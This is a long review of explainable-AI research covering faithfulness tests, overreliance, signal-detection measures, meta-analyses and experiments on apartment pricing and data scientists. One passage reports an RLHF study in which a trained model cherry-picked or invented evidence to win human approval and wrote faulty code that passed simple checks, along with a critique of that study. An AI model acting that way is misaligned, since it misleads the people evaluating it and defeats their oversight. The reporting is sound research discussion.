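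Tests that leave people out have to assume something about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing ones:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A researcher who accepts this can treat high fidelity as evidence of faithfulness. It fails if an explanation model can match the lender's decisions by using income where the system uses postcode.
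- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. Two nearly identical loan applications with the same result should therefore get nearly identical explanations.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. This allows an erasure test, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and check whether the output changes.

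Jacovi and Goldberg set these out without endorsing them all. Like Rudin, they hold that an approximation must be wrong somewhere, so they expect every explanation method to fail a strict test eventually. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not another.

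A more recent proposal also uses an observer, but measures predictions instead of opinions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. The observer predicts with and without the explanation, and only the improvement counts. This excludes whatever the observer would have guessed anyway, which simpler tests can wrongly credit to the explanation, as belief bias shows. Language models' explanations of their own answers did improve observers' predictions. The test cannot show whether those explanations named the right cause, since an explanation based on income could also help an observer predict decisions that depended on postcode.

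### When simplifying is teaching and when it is manipulation

A physics teacher who leaves out friction also gives up accuracy to suit the audience. Herman's definition would class the lesson as a persuasive explanation, which seems unfair if the lesson is good. Freiesleben and König (2023) argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that no explanation will be faithful to every aspect of a model, because models can be as complex as their developers like but explanations have to be simple. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and argues that users may gain more from an explanation that makes sense in their own context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. If every usable explanation adapts to its audience, Herman's warning might seem to apply to all of them.

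Both of Herman's remedies allow for adaptation, though, as long as someone keeps track of how much accuracy is lost. They don't settle which inaccuracies are acceptable. Philosophers of science have long worked on that question, because scientific models contain many deliberate falsehoods.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two simplifications. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they never interacted, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. In 2021, a Dutch government institute used a model of nitrogen pollution that let pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped it. According to the theory Sullivan applies, a simplification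 may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains.

Whether the lender's two-factor list passes this test depends on the applicant. The applicant in the earlier example scored 27 and would have scored 32 without the 5-point penalty for postcode. That is still short of the 40 needed, so a list that omits postcode fairly explains the refusal. Another applicant who scored 37 with the same penalty would have scored 42 without it and received the loan, so the same list would hide a factor that decided the case. Even the first applicant would need to know about postcode to judge whether the lender treats some neighbourhoods worse than others.

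In Sullivan's assessment, both counterfactuals and the leading methods for ranking factors, including LIME and SHAP, often distort things that do make a difference.

It also matters whether readers know where a simplification stops working. A physics student learns that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, where other laws apply, but a rejected applicant whose letter lists two factors usually isn't told when that explanation fails. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot understand, and even worse if someone has tuned the description to hide undesirable features of the system.

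A lender could partly meet their condition by adding one sentence: "We also considered six other factors, including your postcode, which lowered your score slightly." It would not meet the condition if it left postcode out of the explanation because test readers found it upsetting, or if it described the limits in terms applicants could not follow.

Motive is a less useful guide to whether an explanation deceives. Tekkesinoglu (2026) argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that deceptive explanations can also arise without malice, from a mix of technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues conclude from a research review and a user study that people tend to trust explanations too much, which leaves them open to deception by output that follows the field's own advice on good explanations.

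Freiesleben and König distinguish explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. The distinction does not depend on motive. "Your debts are high" is a good reason to refuse someone a loan whether or not the system took debt into account. If it did not, the statement may still be honest as a justification, but an applicant who takes it for the system's reason will contest something that played no part in the decision.

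Accuracy is harder to separate from persuasion when a language model adds background to an explanation. One expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* distinguished false statements from correct information that the system had not used in the original classification. Correct but unused information may well help a doctor understand a case, but it could also lead the doctor to think the system had used it.

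### What later studies have tested

No one seems to have tested Herman's prediction directly. To do so, researchers would have to follow a family of explanation methods through several rounds of publication and imitation, measuring both fidelity and user ratings each time. The existing evidence bears on separate parts of the argument, and some of it goes against Herman.

User studies may be too rare to have had the influence that Herman feared. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study. A few heavily imitated papers could still have a disproportionate influence, but most methods have never gone through the kind of selection Herman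 described.

However, human taste also influences the choice of methods in other ways. Freiesleben and König describe a typical paper that presents a new method and then shows pictures that match what the reader expects. They say that researchers "(over-)fit" their techniques to human intuition in this way. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds the same fault in many automatic measures, which compare an explanation with what people already know about the subject. That knowledge is independent of the model, so a method can score well without describing the model.

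More user studies would not necessarily fix this. Freiesleben and König think studies are useful for finding out which explanations help a particular audience, but researchers first have to decide what counts as an explanation of the model, and they cannot decide that by surveying users.

Better evidence supports the idea that people may prefer explanations that serve them less well. Five years before Herman's paper, Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* found that people preferred personalised descriptions of cameras but judged the cameras less accurately with them, although the pattern did not recur when people watched short films. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users rated their understanding of how an AI reached its answer highest when the explanation was generated independently of its reasoning.

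*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It found that people preferred reasoning that also led other models to the same answer, though this result rests on only four combinations of models. People's ratings tracked this consistency more closely than how often the answer was right, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could also lead other models to agree on it.

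Language model training provides the closest thing to a test of repeated selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that get high predicted ratings. The thousands of small adjustments towards human approval correspond to Herman's rounds of publication.

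*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how training on human feedback affected a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. After one version of the training, people approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence. In a second task, trained models wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple checks people usually ran.

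These arguments defended an answer and did not describe how the model worked, so the study bears on Herman's prediction only by analogy. Its results are also disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The model that gave out the rewards never saw the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the training, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

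They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges, so although the original figures may be inflated, nobody has shown by how much. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

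The dispute suggests that approval is a more trustworthy guide when the judge can check what is being claimed. A reward model without access to the passage can reward an argument only for sounding right. If it can check the argument against the passage, approval and accuracy can rise together. People who rate explanations of a neural network are usually like the reward model without the passage, because they cannot look inside the network to see whether an explanation is true.

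## How forms of explanation are measured and compared

A lender comparing a two-factor list with a paragraph of prose has to decide who will test them, what the testers will do and what will count as success. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

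In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide applications with the help of each form of explanation, and the lender would count their mistakes. This gives the strongest evidence but takes up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to measure how well people do the task with explanations written by other people, as a standard for automatically generated ones to meet.

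In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials of the real task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output (a simulation task), or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. Lage and colleagues' experiments with imaginary aliens were of this kind. Such tests are cheaper, and researchers can control conditions such as time pressure.

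In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a property of an explanation, such as its fidelity or the number of rules it contains, without testing it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments on people have shown that the type of model is easy to understand. It also suits early-stage methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

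Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to inform each other. For example, if loan officers have two minutes for each application, the simplified task should have a time limit too. Researchers have mostly used the less demanding levels. Suh and colleagues found that very few papers on explainability report any human study. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, reports that researchers in that field rarely run application-grounded tests.

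### What each measure captures and misses

Researchers can measure fidelity, or how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's, without participants. But fidelity does not show whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output, or whether anyone can follow it. It is also hard to measure for explanations that make no predictions of their own, such as highlighted words.

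Simulation accuracy is the share of the system's outputs that people predict correctly. It measures whether they have learned how the system behaves, but not whether they can tell that an output is wrong. For example, a loan officer might predict every refusal correctly without noticing that some of the rejected applicants could afford the loan.

Questionnaires about trust or satisfaction measure how willing people are to use a system, but not whether it deserves their trust. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right and less likely to keep their own correct answers when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out, so trust made no significant difference to accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who trusted an AI more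 used its explanations slightly more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less.

Researchers usually measure reliance by how often people follow an AI's output or switch to it. The overall rate shows how much the system influences people, but not whether they follow it at the right times. To measure that, researchers have to calculate the rate separately for correct and incorrect outputs. The rate for incorrect outputs measures overreliance, and the difference between the two rates measures discernment.

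Even then, the figures don't show how people reached their decisions. Someone who accepts a correct answer without checking it has been lucky, but the usual measures would count this as good judgement. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found through eye-tracking that participants with explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they were meant to judge. Acceptance of the AI's recommendations did not change significantly. The study's interpretation is that the explanation reassured people and replaced their own checks. For language models, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions.

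Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is probably what a lender cares about most. It depends on both the system's accuracy and the user's judgement, so it can rise while the user's judgement gets worse.

Confidence calibration compares how sure people are with how often they are right. If a loan officer's decisions are correct 70% of the time when the officer feels 90% sure, the officer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Measuring calibration can reveal harm that measuring accuracy does not, since an overconfident officer is less likely to ask a colleague. But good calibration does not imply good decisions, because an officer who guesses every time and reports being 50% sure is perfectly calibrated.

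### How accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

Suppose a system recommends approving or refusing each loan, and officers either follow the recommendation or do the opposite. Because there are only two options, an officer who rejects an incorrect recommendation always makes the correct decision. The figures below are invented.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 75% | 90% |
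| Incorrect outputs followed | 40% | 75% |
| Discernment | 35 points | 15 points |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 72% | 77% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 67.5% | 57.5% |

If the system gets 80 of 100 applications right, officers without an explanation follow 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 12 of the 20 incorrect ones, which makes 72 correct decisions. With the explanation, they follow 72 correct recommendations and reject only 5 incorrect ones, which makes 77. They catch fewer than half as many errors but make more correct decisions overall, because they follow 12 more correct recommendations.

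If the system is right only half the time, the same behaviour lowers the lender's accuracy by ten points. The explanation raises accuracy by 15 points on correct outputs and lowers it by 35 on incorrect ones, so the two effects balance when the system is right 70% of the time. A lender could test the explanation on a system that is right 80% of the time, find a benefit, and keep using the explanation after a recession lowers the system's accuracy below 70%. This assumes that officers keep following recommendations at the same rates, although in practice they might notice the decline.

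Even when 80% of the recommendations are correct, the gain is less impressive than it looks. Officers who followed every recommendation without reading anything would be right three percentage points more often than officers with the explanation.

In a recent experiment, accuracy rose in this way without any clear change in discernment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation for each recommendation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second.

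The group with more information followed 77.4% of correct recommendations and 64.6% of incorrect ones, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% in the group with less. Its discernment, the difference between the two rates, was therefore barely better, at 12.8 points instead of 11.6. Participants followed the advice more readily when the photographs and specifications agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict a correct answer.

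Discernment in percentage points has a weakness of its own. It has to shrink as people approach following everything, because neither rate can exceed 100%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid this by using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It replaces the two rates with two other numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

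c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice people follow, F is the share of incorrect advice they follow, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from incorrect. A negative c means they tend to accept advice whatever its quality. In the loan example, the explanation lowers d′ from 0.93 to 0.61 and c from −0.21 to −0.98, so the officers are worse at telling correct advice from incorrect and much more willing to accept advice.

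### Predicting an AI's answer and giving one's own

People doing a simulation task have to study the explanation because they cannot do the task without it, whereas people trying to make a good decision can ignore it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this difference changes which form of explanation performs best.

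Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was wrong about six of them. For half the photographs, it gave an example-based explanation, which showed four pictures of plates it treated as similar. For the other half, it gave a rule-based explanation, which listed the main ingredients it had recognised and left participants to apply what they knew about fatty foods.

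In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They saw the true fat content, so their own knowledge of nutrition did not matter. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 18 without the AI, 19 with its recommendations but no explanations, and 65 with its recommendations and both forms of explanation.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
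| Share of people who preferred this form | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Share of people who preferred this form | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred ingredient lists. The second group also trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists, but caught its errors less often. Discernment was 41 points with examples and 29 with ingredient lists. A developer who chose by preference, as Herman feared, would have given this group the form that made errors harder to catch.

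In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photograph with the four examples could see the mistake. Buçinca and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that the ingredient lists took more thought, so people who could skip that effort did so and went along with the AI.

Eleven people also did the decision task while thinking aloud, a common way of studying how people use software. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made participants pay more attention to them, so this method can also misrepresent ordinary use.

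The decision experiment was small, and the AI and its explanations were simulated, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Their finding about errors is a comparison between the two forms of explanation, so it does not show that examples help people catch more errors than no explanation does.

### When people and the AI are equally accurate

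Many early studies reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a study like this, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgement.

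Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks, and examples within them, on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, people decided whether a review was positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Task | Questions | People alone, in pilot studies | AI alone |
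|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT | 20 | 67% | 65% |

About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The main comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence score, but no explanation. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, or arguments for its two most likely answers. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, the explanations were short written arguments based on a preparation book. Participants earned more for correct answers. Bonuses on the review tasks started at 90% accuracy, so participants could not earn one by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

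Working with the AI helped. On the beer reviews, people in the main experiment scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI scored alone. When an explanation of the answer was added, they scored 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved scores on any of the three tasks compared with showing the AI's answer and confidence.

These flat averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and the LSAT, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to ignore the AI.

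They also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave the case for the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high and added the case for the alternative when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit from a warning, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

Explanations selected by hand did no better than LIME's on the beer and book reviews, though people liked them. For the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-selected adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT.

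Participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Loan officers don't get this feedback, because a borrower may take years to default and no one finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Learning when to distrust the system would therefore be harder for loan officers than it was for the participants.

### What the combined studies show

Soon after these experiments, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the available results, but only nine articles were suitable. In one of them, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), participants had some ability to tell when an AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve it.

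Schemmer and colleagues measured effects as standardised mean differences, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. AI advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.59 compared with no help, a substantial effect. Compared with AI advice alone, the improvement was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.30, so the pooled studies could not show whether explanations helped, harmed or did nothing.

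*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. In an experiment like the one on used cars, where individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, this would be a gain of about one percentage point.

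Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups or selected results to report. In low-risk studies it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The two reviews also differ on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a displayed confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as ordinary AI advice. This difference matters because in Bansal's experiments, explanations failed to improve on the confidence score.

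Haag's review found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for lists of influential factors, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. This is weak evidence that the form makes no difference, because the review covered only overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall accuracy between their two forms, but people caught the AI's errors 15 points more often with one than with the other.

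Berger and colleagues separated discernment from general willingness to follow advice. They reanalysed more than 50,000 decisions from earlier experiments, covering 16 versions of explained advice, and found no clear pattern in how explanations affected either. Half of those versions came from Bansal's review tasks, so the evidence is only partly new.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an improvement from citations that connect a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. Unlike highlighted words, these citations give people something to check. People who had them tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who had no explanation. These results are for ratings rather than decisions.

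### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

A loan officer who follows a correct recommendation may have judged it well or may have already planned to make the same decision. To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask people to decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's output.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it. Ten studies compared only the final decision with the AI's output. Another ten used two rates that depend on the first decision as well:

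- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

Suppose an officer decides 100 applications and then sees the system's recommendations. The two disagree on 30. The system is right on 20 of these, and the officer switches on 8, so relative AI reliance is 40%. The officer was right on the other 10 and keeps the original decision on 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%. Both measures exclude the 70 applications on which they agreed, because agreement doesn't show how the officer treats advice.

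In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people given advice without explanations switched to correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 80% of the time. They erred mainly by ignoring good advice, so an explanation that simply made them more compliant could raise their accuracy, as in the loan example.

The remaining two studies in the review took what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which measures whether technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. It also counts cases where the person initially agreed with the AI but then changed their mind.

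Asking people for a first decision can make them think harder about the advice that follows. An officer who normally sees the recommendation straight away may therefore rely on it more than the same officer would in the experiment. The measures assume that an output is either right or wrong, which rarely fits a long answer from a language model. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies had no special expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

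### The comparisons a sound study needs

The most important control is a group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In Buçinca's decision experiment, people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with AI recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Without the recommendation-only group, the experiment would have shown that explained advice improved accuracy by 28 points, although 22 of those points came from the advice itself. Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no suitable control group.

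The comparison group should see everything real users would see except the explanation. If a lender's software already displays a confidence score, the comparison group needs one too, or researchers may attribute the score's benefit to the explanation. Researchers can add a group that sees an explanation with no real information, to find out whether people are responding to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

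Experiments can compare people who use the AI with people who work without it, to test whether it helps, and with the AI alone, to test whether people improve on its accuracy. In the used-car experiment, all four groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

Researchers also need to report results for correct and incorrect outputs separately, and to include enough incorrect ones. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw only four incorrect outputs. With so few errors per person, a study needs many participants to detect a change in overreliance. Including more errors would help, but it would make the AI less accurate than the one people will use, and participants might become warier of it.

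Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups and published their planned analysis in advance, each of which guards against a different source of bias that Haag found. They also stated that their experiment could not reliably detect overall differences in accuracy smaller than 3.7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's average.

A lender may also want to know whether explaining the advice is the best use of its staff. Berger and colleagues compared explained advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equal in two. Explained advice did better in the other three, all from the fake hotel reviews, where a second person's opinion was little better than chance. Without explanations,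 the tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

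## When showing users the whole model makes them worse at spotting its errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people predictions from a model of apartment prices. People who could also see every number in the model corrected its biggest mistakes less than people who saw only its predictions. A lender that shows its loan officers the whole scoring formula to help them catch bad scores could run into the same problem.

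The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. They expected people to find a small, visible model easiest to predict and to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. They did not initially predict who would be better at correcting the model's errors. Someone who understands a model may spot its errors more easily, but may also be more willing to follow it.

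### One set of predictions, four presentations

The participants were members of the American public who did paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model trained on real sales. Its simpler version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet, this gives $878,000. The multipliers are the model's coefficients. A second version also used bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. It was about as accurate as the first.

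Each participant saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the team chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation. In the first two experiments, a fifth group worked without a model.

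In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Suppose that the model predicts $1 million for one of them. The study's measures work as follows:

- **Simulation error** is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at that prediction. Someone who guesses $1.2 million has a simulation error of $200,000.
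- **Deviation** is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the sale price. Someone who estimates $900,000 deviates by $100,000.
- **Weight of advice**, which the team used in the third experiment, is |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|. Someone who starts at $800,000 and moves to $900,000 has gone half the way to the model's figure, so the weight is 0.5.

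A small deviation is good only when the model is right. The last two apartments tested cases where it is wrong. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overvalues such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom home that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Apartment 12, which the team invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom.

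### Easier to predict but harder to correct

As expected, people with the visible two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate on average than the people adjusting its figures. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not affect how closely they followed it.

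On apartment 12, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. On apartment 11, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's prediction, although people who could see the coefficients gave less accurate prices. People who had no model priced this apartment more accurately than people who had one.

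New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment divided all the prices by ten to match those of typical American homes. The main results appeared again with 750 new participants.

People who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients had every number they needed to calculate its predictions, yet they guessed those predictions less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no coefficients. They also strayed furthest from the predictions on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. This pattern appeared in both experiments, but the team found it only when it went back over the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

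### Testing for information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They used the third and fourth experiments to look for the cause.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction of apartment 12 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction of apartment 12 |
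| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment was meant to measure weight of advice. In a pilot, people priced each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned its rule from earlier apartments. Learning the rule may be a benefit of a simple, visible model, but it would have spoiled the measurement. In the full experiment, people therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard about a model, then revised their estimates.

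Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, but this comparison changed both visibility and the number of features. When the appendix separates these factors, visibility does have a significant effect (p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported statistics imply that people gave more weight to the visible models.

The harm on unusual apartments disappeared in the third experiment, in which people priced each apartment before seeing the model. The 2021 version of the paper gives two possible reasons. First, people might have noticed the odd layout before any coefficients could distract them. Second, the difference might be due to anchoring, in which a number already in view influences a person's estimate. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess at the model's prediction when they gave their own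 price. Those who knew what the model added for a bathroom had guessed high, while the others had guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. It used only the two-feature model and added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning in red about the "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who could see the coefficients again corrected the model's predictions less for both unusual apartments, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Participants who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

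This fits information overload but does not prove it. The model in the fourth experiment had only two coefficients and a constant, which is not much to take in. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should have made correction much harder than two, but the team saw no strong effect of the number of features. Visible coefficients also give people a reason to accept a high price, since the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom. A warning might weaken that reason as well as draw attention to the layout. The team recorded prices and confidence but did not measure where people looked.

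The experiments were also limited to lay people and one kind of linear model, and only three of the apartments were unusual. Two of those were invented and had no true price, so "correcting" the model's prediction meant moving away from a figure that was plainly too high. Participants received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so accuracy earned them nothing extra. People with the two-feature model also had more information about each apartment than the model used. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after a model that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema and should be ignored once that person has broken a leg. Some participants may have thought that a model using two facts out of eight was too crude, whether or not they could see its coefficients.

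The team itself designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. A developer or auditor with time to look for faults could use a visible model in the same way.

### Experts can misread the working too

Two researchers from the apartment study also worked on *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of people who look for such faults professionally. The team observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

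Six of the eleven participants had a readable additive model (GAM). The other five had a more complex model with SHAP explanations. Both tools showed their results as charts. The researchers planted several faults in the data and asked questions that gave participants a chance to notice six common problems.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
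| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs contained the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

On average, each person noticed 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet when asked how confident they were that they understood the charts, they gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. The filled-in ages produced a conspicuous spike at 38, because the researchers had changed only the records of high earners. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

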